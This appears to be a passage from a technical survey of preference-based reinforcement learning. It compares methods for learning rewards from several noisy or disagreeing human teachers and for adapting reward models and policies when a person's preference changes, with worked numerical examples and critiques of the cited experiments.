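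Hosseini and colleagues resolve disagreements between teachers by majority. The reward model starts at zero for every segment and all teachers start with equal trust, so the first update fits everyone's feedback with equal weight, and the larger group determines its direction. They tested this on artificial data, without an agent, and counted how often the program learned the correct reward instead of its reverse. The table shows the results of 200 runs.

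| Teachers | Reward model starts at zero | Reward model starts with large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 backwards | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 backwards | 0% | 62.5% |

Another experiment covered every mix of ten teachers. Starting from zero, the program found the correct reward about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered backwards ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. Random teachers had little effect on this result. A teacher who was backwards only some of the time got a trust value near zero or slightly above it, so the program mostly ignored that teacher's answers instead of reversing them.

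### Trust values in full training runs

Hosseini and colleagues then trained agents on four tasks. On three of these, they compared TriTrust with PEBBLE, RIME and another method for noisy answers, using ten runs each. Four simulated teachers each judged different pairs.

| Task | One teacher in four backwards | One teacher in four random |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping an object into a hole | TriTrust reaches about 85% success, RIME about half that, and PEBBLE stays near zero | All methods learn; TriTrust finishes first and RIME second |
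| Opening a door | TriTrust keeps a high success rate; PEBBLE does much worse | TriTrust still does well |
| Cheetah | TriTrust returns about 800 and RIME 570, the best of the others | TriTrust leads by less, and only late in training |

The lead is larger with a backwards teacher because pooling that teacher with three reliable ones halves the margin by which the better segment in a pair wins. The program then needs four times as many answers. Reversing the backwards teacher's answers avoids this. A random teacher cuts the margin by only a quarter, and ignoring that teacher reduces the number of answers needed by only a quarter.

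Hosseini and colleagues point out that RIME targets individual wrong answers, so a teacher who consistently reverses the correct preference falls outside its intended use. But if each teacher gets a random share of the pairs, a method that ignores which teacher gave each answer receives much the same data as it would with 25% uniform noise, which RIME was built to handle. TriTrust's advantage therefore probably comes largely from using the teachers' identities.

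On Walker, the fourth task, they tested only TriTrust, varying the mix of teachers and the feedback budget. With 500 comparisons, TriTrust achieved a return of 263 with two reliable teachers and three random ones. Replacing one of the random teachers with a backwards one raised the return to 533. At small budgets, the backwards teacher was more useful than the random one in three of four such tests, but the difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Each figure comes from only five runs.

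### Asking several teachers the same question

TriTrust does not require two people to judge the same pair. Crowd-PrefRL, the method of Chhan and colleagues, has everyone judge every pair and combines their answers into one label before fitting the reward.

The program estimates each teacher's accuracy from how often the teachers agree with one another. Each answer is recorded as +1 or −1, and teacher i is right with probability pᵢ. If the teachers' errors are independent, the covariance between the answers of teachers i and j is proportional to (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1). The program can therefore work out the relative sizes of these factors from the answers alone, using the main eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and it takes them as voting weights. A teacher who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.8, four times the 0.2 given to a teacher who is right 60% of the time.

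Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 teachers, with 100 crowds of each size and teacher error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90% of cases, usually by no more than four percentage points. It also produced better agents on Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah in a crowd where it led by about four points, but it brought little benefit in a crowd where the two votes were about equally accurate.

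The method's main drawback is that every teacher has to judge the same pairs. With 15 teachers, 1,000 labels take 15,000 answers, which TriTrust could use to cover 15,000 different pairs. The weighting also relies on the assumption that teachers' errors are independent. If most teachers miss the same detail in a clip, the program gives them more weight because they agree with one another.

Deep Crowd-BT (Zhang and Kashima, 2023) learns from a fixed set of recordings. According to Hosseini and colleagues, it estimates the reliability of each answer from who gave it, what others said about the same pair and what the current reward model predicts. Reliability can therefore vary between one teacher's answers, whereas TriTrust gives each teacher a single trust value for all pairs. Deep Crowd-BT could therefore suit a teacher who judges walking well but grasping badly, but it again depends on several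 people judging the same pair.

### Several reward models instead of one

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, divide the reward model instead of weighting the teachers. Their network contains four reward models, called experts, and a router that looks at the whole segment σ and decides how much each expert counts:

$$\hat r_t(\sigma)=\sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat r_t^{\,k}(\sigma)$$

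The weights gₖ add up to 1, and an extra term in the loss keeps the router from using only one expert.

PrefMoE learned from real human answers about recorded behaviour. On six sets of walking and running data with answers from 100 people, agents trained with it scored 84.3 on average, versus 77.4 for the same network with a single expert and 67.3 for a version of RIME adapted to recordings. On five robot-arm tasks with answers from 10 people, its advantage over a single expert was only 1.2 percentage points, and it did worse at opening a door.

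Yuan and colleagues attribute the gains to differences in what people value. When they increased the pool from 10 people to 100 while keeping the number of pairs the same, the single-expert network got much worse and PrefMoE barely changed. But the router's input is only the clip, not the identity of the person answering. So although PrefMoE can learn to apply different standards to different kinds of movement, it has to make one prediction for two people who give opposite answers about the same pair, just as an ordinary reward model does.

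Extra experts also helped with purely random errors. For each additional 10% of flipped answers, PrefMoE lost about 3.4 points and the single-expert network lost about 6.8. A larger pool of teachers may have more careless members as well as more varied tastes, and the experiment does not show which of these PrefMoE was handling.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) trained a separate reward model for each of 50 people. Each person had watched an agent learn to bowl, search for treasure or play hide and seek, and had rated it continuously for five or ten minutes. Ji and Chen found that the same person often rated similar behaviour very differently at different times, perhaps because people expect more of an agent later in training. They therefore compared ratings only within five-second windows, each of which contained ten short clips and so gave 45 pairs. They counted ratings that differed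 by less than 5% of the scale as ties.

In the voting version, all 50 reward models vote on each pair, and the program combines their votes into a label between 0 and 1. It then trains a new reward model on these labels, which keep some information about how divided the group was. Agents trained on them did better than agents trained on simple majority labels in all three tasks. Pooling everyone's data into one reward model worked better for bowling, but voting worked better on the two harder tasks, where it also did better than a reward written by experts.

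Voting also made it matter less which people gave the ratings. With the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, individual reward models beat a standard method that predicts the ratings directly. With all 50 people, they did slightly worse than that method on the treasure task. The voting version did about equally well with either group.

Part of voting's lead over individual models comes from using up to 50 times as much human feedback, or more than eight hours for each of the harder tasks. The comparison with pooled data is fairer because both methods use everyone's ratings. But everyone judged the same assigned task, so the study mainly tests differences in care and judgement and does not show that voting would work for people with opposed goals.

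### When a less careful teacher is more useful

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows why always asking the most careful teacher can be a mistake. A teacher who never errs picks the better of two options however small the difference between them, so the answers don't reveal how much better it is. If a teacher sometimes picks the worse option, the designer can infer that the difference is small.

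Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an answer reveals about an unknown number, makes this precise. For a gap of Δ and a teacher with steadiness β, it equals

$$I=\beta^2 P(1-P),\qquad P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

If the gap is 1, the information is 0.20 for β = 1, 0.42 for β = 2, 0.28 for β = 4 and 0.005 for β = 10. The teacher with β = 2 is therefore about 90 times as informative about the size of the gap as the much steadier teacher with β = 10. If the gap is close to zero, however, the steadier teacher is always more informative.

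Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers who compared restaurants and whose β values ranged from 0 to 4. For each question, their program chose the teacher whose answer should improve its estimate most. It began with steady teachers to learn which features were good or bad, then moved to less steady ones to learn how much each feature mattered. Over 100 questions, this worked better than either always asking the steadiest teacher or choosing one at random.

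The program knew each teacher's β in advance, and all the teachers shared one goal. In practice, a designer would first have to measure β, because they can infer the size of a gap from a teacher's mistakes only if they know how often that teacher makes them. The agent needs exact gaps when it has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one, but not when it only has to choose the best of a few options.

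### When teachers want different things

None of these ways of correcting mistakes resolves a conflict over goals. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that pooling imposes a choice anyway. The fitted preferences are an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the answers. For a group with share η, the distance between the pooled reward's parameters and the group's own is at least

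$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\eta)}{4D}$$

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and D limits the size of the features. The bound for a group that gives 10% of the answers is 1.8 times as large as for an equally distinctive group that gives half. Collecting more answers in the same proportions does not reduce it. In a test with a small language model, most of the feedback favoured positive film reviews and a minority favoured short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

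Suppose 80% of people want a fast robot and 20% want a cautious one, and that their rewards for three ways of moving are as follows:

| Behaviour | Reward for the 80% | Reward for the 20% | Weighted average | Reward of the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Jog | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Walk | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 2 |

Averaging selects sprinting, which produces the largest total benefit. It also counts everyone equally, at least if everyone gives the same number of answers. But it leaves the minority with nothing, and a group that answers more questions gets more influence even if the robot affects that group less. A designer can instead fit a reward for each group and choose the weights directly, an approach that *MPO* (2025) reviews alongside MaxMin-RLHF. This makes the choice visible, but someone still has to justify the weights.

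MaxMin-RLHF selects jogging because it maximises the reward of the group that does worst. It finds the groups with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which group each answer comes from and refitting each group's reward. Maximising the worst-off group's reward protects a small group even if it gave few answers, but it can also make everyone else much worse off for the sake of a tiny group. For example, if one behaviour gives 99% of people a reward of 10 and the rest 1, while another gives everyone 2, MaxMin-RLHF selects the second.

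Averaging and max-min both need rewards that are comparable between groups, which comparisons alone do not provide. Adding 8 to all the minority's rewards would not change any of its answers, but the max-min rule would then choose sprinting. Adding a constant does not affect which behavior averaging chooses, but rescaling one group's rewards can. Fitted rewards are in units of the teachers' noise, so a group that answers more consistently gets larger rewards and therefore more weight. The Borda count avoids both problems because it ignores how strong the preferences are.

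The remaining option is to train a separate agent for each group, so that the 80% get a sprinting robot and the 20% get a walking one. Chhan and colleagues simulated 110 teachers who wanted a one-legged robot to run forward and 40 who wanted it to jump high. Their program grouped the teachers by their voting weights alone, then combined the answers within each group. The resulting labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

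With this approach, people don't have to compromise, but each group's reward model learns from fewer answers. The program also has to work out which reward suits a new user, and the approach doesn't help when everyone shares one robot. The groups may also be hard to identify. Later in training, Chhan and colleagues' robot had learned to run and jump well at the same time, so the two groups gave the same answers and the program could no longer tell them apart. This is harmless while one agent satisfies both groups, but it could matter if their goals later conflict.

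### When several answers are acceptable

People sometimes disagree only because they have to pick one winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 Malaysians prompts about local issues, each with three answers from language models. Three people judged the answers to each prompt and could accept any number of them. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, where 1957 refers to the Federation of Malaya and 1963 to the formation of Malaysia.

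For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges. A system that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others and exaggerate the differences between answers. The answers in position A won 57 prompts and those in position C only 14, but A had majority support on 79 prompts and C on 73.

Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence of several valid cultural and practical viewpoints. The written reasons sometimes support that interpretation, but the 79% figure does not. People accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each judgement had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but it does not show that they fall into groups with different viewpoints.

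Some apparent conflicts in preference-based training may therefore be weak preferences between two good options. Letting teachers declare a tie would avoid some of these conflicts. But a tie does not show whether both clips are good or both are bad, so asking separately whether each clip is acceptable would add information. Chua and colleagues also point out that max-min training and personal rewards do not by themselves solve the problem if the system keeps only one answer per prompt.

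### How a minority can look like a bad teacher

TriTrust assumes that all teachers share a goal. Suppose three teachers want a robot to run fast and a fourth sincerely wants it to move slowly. The fourth teacher's answers contradict the others' as consistently as if that person had mixed up the keys. The program therefore assigns that teacher negative trust and reverses the answers, which then train the robot to move faster. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could override valid minority views in this way.

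A teacher whose goals partly differ from the majority's can look careless. A teacher who agrees with the majority's reward on 60% of pairs gets a low trust value whether the other 40% are mistakes or deliberate choices. Crowd-PrefRL has the same weakness when it produces a single label for everyone. In a smaller test with 11 teachers who wanted the robot to run and 4 who wanted it to jump, the two groups' voting weights fell on opposite sides of about zero.

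Repeating questions can distinguish a careless teacher from one who consistently disagrees with the others, but a teacher who gives reversed answers is also consistent. A designer could add a few comparisons on which everyone should agree, such as between a robot that completes the task and one that breaks. A teacher who gets these right but disagrees elsewhere probably has a different goal. It would also help to ask teachers why they disagree before reversing their answers.

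Real teachers may agree about falls but not about speed, judge some situations better than others, or exaggerate to get their way. Simulations rarely include such people. Páez Franco (2024), in *The Human Factor*, simulated "conflicting feedback" by reversing randomly chosen preferences, which amounts to uniform noise. Reversing 25% of them significantly reduced performance in two of three tasks, a lunar lander and a walking robot. But each reversal was independent of the others, while a person who dislikes fast movement objects to every fast clip. In TriTrust's main tests, there is a single reward, and each teacher follows it reliably, answers at random or reverses it. In Crowd-PrefRL's minority test, each teacher has one of two fixed goals.

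The studies with real people also don't show whether the agents did what a minority wanted. Ji and Chen, and Yuan and colleagues, scored their agents by the task's own measure of success, and an agent could score high on that measure while ignoring the minority. To find out, researchers would have to show the finished agents to the people who trained them and report each group's judgment separately.

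## Experiments on adapting to a new or changed preference

When a teacher's goal changes, their earlier answers are out of date, so the program should follow the new ones rather than compromise between old and new, as it might between two teachers who disagree.

### Where the delay arises

Suppose a robot has learned to run, and its owner now wants it to walk slowly. Six things have to happen first:

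1. The robot has to show something like the new behaviour. If every clip shows running, the owner can only pick the slower of two runs.
2. The owner has to answer questions about these clips.
3. The new answers have to outweigh the old ones that contradict them.
4. The program has to refit the reward model.
5. The program has to rescore its stored experience, as PEBBLE does.
6. The policy has to learn to walk slowly.

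Collecting answers about a new preference can take far less time than retraining the policy. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) adapted a four-legged Spot robot that followed a person around a room so that it stayed on one side of that person. This took 100 comparisons. A program answered them, but a person could have done so in five to eight minutes. The questions came ten at a time, every 20,000 training steps, so the last ones arrived after roughly 200,000 of the million steps for which the policy trained. A reward model that needed half as many answers would have saved a person a few minutes, but the robot would still have needed training.

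### Old answers against new ones

Suppose the owner repeatedly compares the same two clips, one of a run and one of a slow walk. The owner preferred the run the first 100 times and now prefers the walk every time. If all answers have equal weight, the best-fitting gap in returns is the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts. After 50 new answers, the gap is ln(100/50), or 0.69, still in favour of the run. It reaches zero after 100 new answers, and the 101st reverses the order. Reaching a gap of 1 in favour of the walk takes 272 new answers.

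The program can instead give older answers less weight. Suppose that, starting when the owner changes their mind, each new answer reduces the weight of every stored answer by 5%. After n new answers, the old ones have a total weight of 100 × 0.95ⁿ and the new ones a total of 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). The new answers outweigh the old ones from the 35th new answer on. If the program had reduced the weights this way from the start, the 100 old answers would have had a total weight of only 19.9 when the owner's preference changed, and 14 new answers would have outweighed them.

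Fading also makes the program more sensitive to noise. With 5% fading, the stored answers never carry more information than about 39 equally weighted ones, however many there are. The table shows the effect on the earlier pair with returns of 3 and 2, after a long history of answers. The last two columns give the approximate chance that the program ranks the pair wrongly at any given moment, even though the teacher's preference hasn't changed.

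| Weight lost with each new answer | Opposite answers needed to reverse the fit | Equally weighted answers the data are worth | Wrong ranking, 20% of answers flipped | Wrong ranking, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 199 | Under 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 14 | 39 | 4% | 12% |
| 10% | 7 | 19 | 10% | 21% |

With 5% fading, an owner who has mixed up the keys would also reverse the fit after 14 answers, which take about a minute at three to five seconds each.

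Fading answers by age also discards old ones that are still right. An owner who wants a slower robot still doesn't want it to fall over, but the comparisons that taught the robot not to fall are probably among the oldest.

### Preparing a reward model on earlier tasks

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* avoids the contest between old and new answers. The program uses comparisons from earlier tasks only to find a good starting point for the reward model's parameters ψ. It does this with MAML, a 2017 algorithm for *meta-learning*, which means learning how to learn new tasks quickly:

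$$\min_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L(\psi,D_i),\,D_i\big)$$

Here Dᵢ is the set of comparisons for earlier task i, L is the usual loss and α is the size of one training step. The expression in the inner brackets is the reward model after one step of training on that task. MAML therefore looks for parameters that fit each earlier task well after a small adjustment, rather than before it.

For a new task, the program starts from these parameters and adjusts them to the answers about that task. Each time more answers arrive, it goes back to the prepared parameters and adjusts them again to all the answers about the task. A version that continued training from its latest parameters did worse.

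Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on ten robot-arm tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 simulated comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. They then tried six new tasks with a twentieth of the feedback that PEBBLE had used. The agents reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of them, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so little feedback. On three tasks, halving the feedback again made little difference. In a test with the Cheetah, a reward model trained on ten other target speeds learned a new one from about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE did not come close with 1,000.

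The human trials were small. One person who knew the method well trained agents on four tasks. The agents learned to close a window, which PEBBLE failed to learn at all from that person's answers. Answering took between 22 minutes and an hour, depending on the task, with four policies training at the same time. In another test, four people familiar with robot learning each gave 48 answers per agent to teach a simple arm to reach a hidden target. All four got a better agent from the prepared reward model than from PEBBLE. Performance held up fairly well until a person's agreement with the task reward fell below 75%, since each mistake has a larger effect when there are so few answers.

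The method saves the teacher time but removes only part of the delay in adapting, because the policy still has to learn the new task by training on the adapted reward.

### Changing only a small part of the reward model

People often want a robot to keep doing its job, but in a different style. Training the whole reward model on a small set of new comparisons can erase what it learned about the job, which Marta and colleagues call *catastrophic reward forgetting*. In one of their examples, a robot arm can already close a drawer, and the user wants it to approach from the right. After ordinary training on 200 new comparisons, the reward model gave high rewards only to a narrow range of behaviour, and a robot trained on it might push the table from the right instead of closing the drawer.

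Marta and colleagues freeze the old reward model and add a correction to each hidden layer. If W is a layer's table of weights, the new layer uses

$$W+BA$$

where B and A are two much thinner tables, and only these change during training. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 numbers. With the width of 16 that they used, B and A together have 8,192, or one-eighth as many. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the old one. Researchers developed this technique, *low-rank adaptation*, for language models.

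The tests compared FLoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and with co-training, which does the same but also keeps the old comparisons in the data. A simulated teacher judged clips by the sum of the old reward and a style reward, with errors on about 10% of pairs. Each cell in the table gives the return on the old task, then the return for style. Higher is better for both.

| Task | New comparisons | FLoRA | Co-training | Full fine-tuning |
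|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 200 | 3,576 / −94 | 2,432 / −29 | 2,971 / −18 |
| Closing a drawer | 400 | 4,622 / −4 | 3,663 / −3 | 3,412 / −11 |
| Pressing a button | 200 | 1,044 / −13 | 1,035 / −5 | 210 / −22 |
| Walker | 50 | 482 / 633 | 561 / 826 | 328 / 722 |
| Walker | 100 | 686 / 917 | 622 / 916 | 333 / 864 |

In all 12 combinations of task and budget, FLoRA kept more of the old task than full fine-tuning did. It was less successful at learning the new style, with the best style return in only two of the 12 cases when SURF is included in the comparison. With the smallest budgets, it sometimes seems to have changed too little (see the first drawer row and the first Walker row). Designers can adjust the weight of the correction, but in a test on Cheetah, increasing it improved the style and lowered the return on the old task.

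Co-training did well on style even though the old comparisons far outnumbered the new ones (500 to 50 on Walker, for example). This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because the new goal added something to the old one, so most of the old answers were probably still correct and the new ones didn't have to outweigh them. The experiments don't include the harder case of an owner who wants the opposite of what they wanted before. Marta and colleagues expect that low-rank changes may be insufficient when a model needs large changes.

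On the real Spot robot, SURF reached its position beside the person in 75% of 20 trials, FLoRA in 65% and full fine-tuning in 10%. However, SURF nearly collided with the person in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for FLoRA.

### Describing a person with a few weights

If many people's preferences combine the same few criteria, the program can learn the criteria once and then only has to find out how much each matters to a new person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, do this for language models. The reward of person h is

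$$r_h=w_{h1}\phi_1+w_{h2}\phi_2+\dots+w_{hd}\phi_d$$

A neural network learns the features φ from comparisons made by many people, using a record of who made each one. For a new person, the program freezes the features and fits only the weights w. This is logistic regression, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

The main test used 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length and number of adverbs. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property, so there were 8,192 possible users. The program wasn't given these properties and had to learn its own features. It adapted well to 500 new users with 30 comparisons from each. With ten comparisons, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did no better than chance with the same number of comparisons in their prompts.

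Recording who gave each answer was essential. When the program learned its features from pooled answers and then fitted personal weights, it did no better than a single reward model for everyone, apparently because pooling had removed the differences between people before the features could capture them.

Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a reward model's average loss on its training data can differ from its loss on the whole population. With m people who give n answers each, the limit is roughly proportional to

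$$\sqrt{\frac{A/n+B}{m}}$$

where A measures how much the loss varies within one person's answers and B how much it varies between people. More answers per person reduce only the first term. If A and B are equal, 1,000 people with 10 answers each give a limit one-third as large as 100 people with 100 answers each. A designer who wants to serve new users should therefore spread the questions over many people.

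These tests involved no real users. In one, Barreto and colleagues used publicly available reward models as stand-ins for people, because the models had learned from human answers. With 50 comparisons from a new stand-in, personal weights did as well as or clearly better than a shared reward in most cases.

### Changing the policy without retraining it

A language model can use a personal reward almost immediately by generating several answers and showing the one with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues found that this worked better with more answers to choose from. A walking robot needs a different method, because its policy has to produce a suitable force many times a second.

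In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) train one policy for a family of goals, such as running in different directions, and give it a code for the goal as an extra input. To adapt it to a new goal, the program draws a set of candidate codes, asks ten questions and picks the code that contradicts the fewest answers. The policy can then pursue that goal immediately.

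The difficulty is that a single wrong answer can rule out the right code. Their method, ANOLE, therefore assumes that up to two of the ten answers are wrong. It gives each code a score that counts the ways in which the remaining answers could still turn out without exceeding this limit:

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{2-c}\binom{10-k}{\ell}$$

k is the number of questions answered so far, and c is the number of answers that contradict the code. Every code starts with 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 possible error patterns. After the first question, a code that agrees with the answer keeps 46 and a code that contradicts it keeps 10. Three contradictions eliminate a code. The program picks questions for which either answer would remove about half of the total.

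By the same count, the method can guarantee the right choice among at most 18 codes after ten answers, because there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten answers and each code takes up 56 of them. The method still works because the codes describe a narrow family of goals, in which a neighbouring code is often good enough.

In simulations with 20% of answers flipped, ANOLE clearly beat a version that dropped a code after one contradiction. Without errors, the two did equally well. Ren and colleagues also had one person answer the questions for three tasks. That person saw the robot's path on a flat diagram, knew which direction it was supposed to take and made errors on 6.2% of pairs. The agents did better than they had with 20% of answers flipped, but the test gives little evidence of how they would do with people who have to judge ordinary video or work out what they want.

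Yang and colleagues cover a much wider range of goals. Their method, FB-PbRL, first learns from recordings without any reward. Two neural networks learn to predict how much time the robot will spend in each state after a given action. The second network also turns every state into a list of numbers, and the program represents a goal as a list z of the same length. If b₁ and b₂ are the average lists for two segments, the predicted chance that a teacher prefers the first is

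$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z\cdot(b_1-b_2)}}$$

Finding z is a small logistic regression, much like fitting the weights for a new person, but here the policy also takes z as an input, so a new z changes the behaviour directly. In a second version, the program keeps training the networks and the policy while it searches for z.

The table shows average returns for four goals per robot, using 2,000 comparisons generated by a program. The last column gives the best of five earlier methods that also learn from recordings.

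| Robot | Search for z only | Search and further training | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 533 | 763 | 254 |
| Quadruped | 663 | 847 | 631 |
| PointMass (a dot in a maze) | 69 | 571 | 338 |

The search alone beat the earlier methods on the two walking robots, but the best results took further training. Learning from the recordings took about 20 hours and is needed only once per robot, while the further training took about 10 hours per goal. On Walker, it overtook the best earlier method after roughly one hour. The number of comparisons mattered less than computing time. In a separate test on Quadruped, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the return by only about 10%.

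Language models can take a user's preferences directly from the prompt. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used more than a million synthetic preferences to train a model to read a few of a user's past choices, write a short description of that user and then answer a new question accordingly. Its answers beat those of an unpersonalised model 87% of the time for synthetic users and 70% of the time for real people. Adaptation therefore helped real users too, but less than the results for synthetic users suggested.

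### Noisy labels and the Adroit data

Yang and colleagues also tested FB-PbRL with corrupted answers. On Quadruped, it still beat the earlier methods at a noise ratio of 20%. As the ratio approached 50%, all the methods compared did much worse, and FB-PbRL's lead shrank. The noise ratio includes more than reversed answers, because the program replaced each clear preference it corrupted with either the opposite preference or a tie, chosen at random. If both were equally likely, only about 10% of clear preferences were reversed at a ratio of 20%, and correct preferences still outnumbered reversed ones by about two to one near 50%.

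The human labels for Adroit's pen-turning task look far worse. Of the two contradiction rates given earlier, the 60% is for recordings of human demonstrations and the 55% is for recordings of a policy that imitates them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the quality of these labels is the main limit on their method. Yet FB-PbRL scored 70 on the first set, close to an earlier method's 76, and 89 on the second, above the earlier method's 75. If the labels described the opposite of the task and the agent had followed them, it should have failed.

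One likely reason, as with Zhou and Biyik's policies, is that the agent can do well just by copying competent behaviour in the recordings. The rates are also uncertain, because the human data set has only 100 pairs. If each rate comes from 100 answers, random answers would produce at least 60 contradictions about 3% of the time and at least 55 about 18% of the time. Adroit's rewards are sparse, so the two segments in a pair may often differ little in reward, in which case a contradiction means little. The labels could be close to random, so the two rates are weak evidence that people wanted something different from the task reward.

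### When earlier learning misleads

All these methods need fewer answers because they assume that a new goal resembles earlier ones. If that assumption is only somewhat wrong, a few more answers can correct it. Suppose earlier tasks give the true goal a probability of 1 in 100, and each answer is right 73% of the time. A right answer multiplies the odds of the true goal by about 2.7, and a wrong one divides them by the same amount. The true goal becomes more likely than not once right answers outnumber wrong ones by five, which takes about 11 answers on average.

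Collecting more answers doesn't help if the reward model can't represent the person's goal. A model with features for speed and smoothness can adapt to someone who cares about either, but not to someone who wants a quiet robot, unless loudness happens to correlate with one of those features. For that person, the fitted weights would describe the closest mixture of speed and smoothness, and a designer couldn't see the problem from the weights alone. The designer could check by holding back some of the new person's answers. If the adapted model predicts these hardly better than chance, either the answers are very noisy or the features leave out something the person cares about.

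Training on earlier tasks can also lead to a needlessly difficult solution. When Hejna and Sadigh had a person teach a robot arm to close a door, the reward model trained on earlier tasks encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, as other tasks had required. PEBBLE, which trains from scratch, made some progress by slamming the arm into the door. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a task very different from the earlier ones.

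Gaps in the recordings can lead to poor results. In the PointMass maze, most recordings came from the top-left room, where the dot starts. FB-PbRL averaged 927 for a goal in that room but only 6 for one in the bottom-right room. More comparisons of the same recordings would probably not have helped, because the agent had hardly any experience of reaching the bottom right.

### Preferences that drift

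In the robot experiments above, the goal is new but stays fixed while the agent learns it. The program can also identify which answers belong to the new goal, so it can set the old ones aside or use them for a separate purpose. None of these experiments tests a preference that shifts gradually during training. The preferences of Ji and Chen's volunteers may have shifted in roughly this way, since they rated similar behaviour differently at different times, but the study did not test whether an agent could adapt.

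Gradual change is harder to handle than a sudden switch. Suppose the chance that a teacher picks the first of two clips falls steadily from 73% to 27% over 1,000 answers, so the preference reverses at answer 500. A reward model that weights all answers equally fits the average so far, which doesn't fall to 50% until answer 1,000. If each answer's weight instead fades by 5% with every new answer, the average lags only 19 answers behind but has a random error of about 8 percentage points. The teacher's chance of picking the first clip takes about 170 answers to fall that far, so the model's ranking of the two clips could flip many times around answer 500.

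Checking for a change before discarding anything may take less of the teacher's time. The program could occasionally repeat 20 old questions that the teacher once found easy. If the teacher normally contradicts 10% of such answers by mistake, six or more contradictions would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The check would take a minute or two and would also show which answers had changed, so a teacher who now wants a slower robot would not have to reteach it how to avoid falling.
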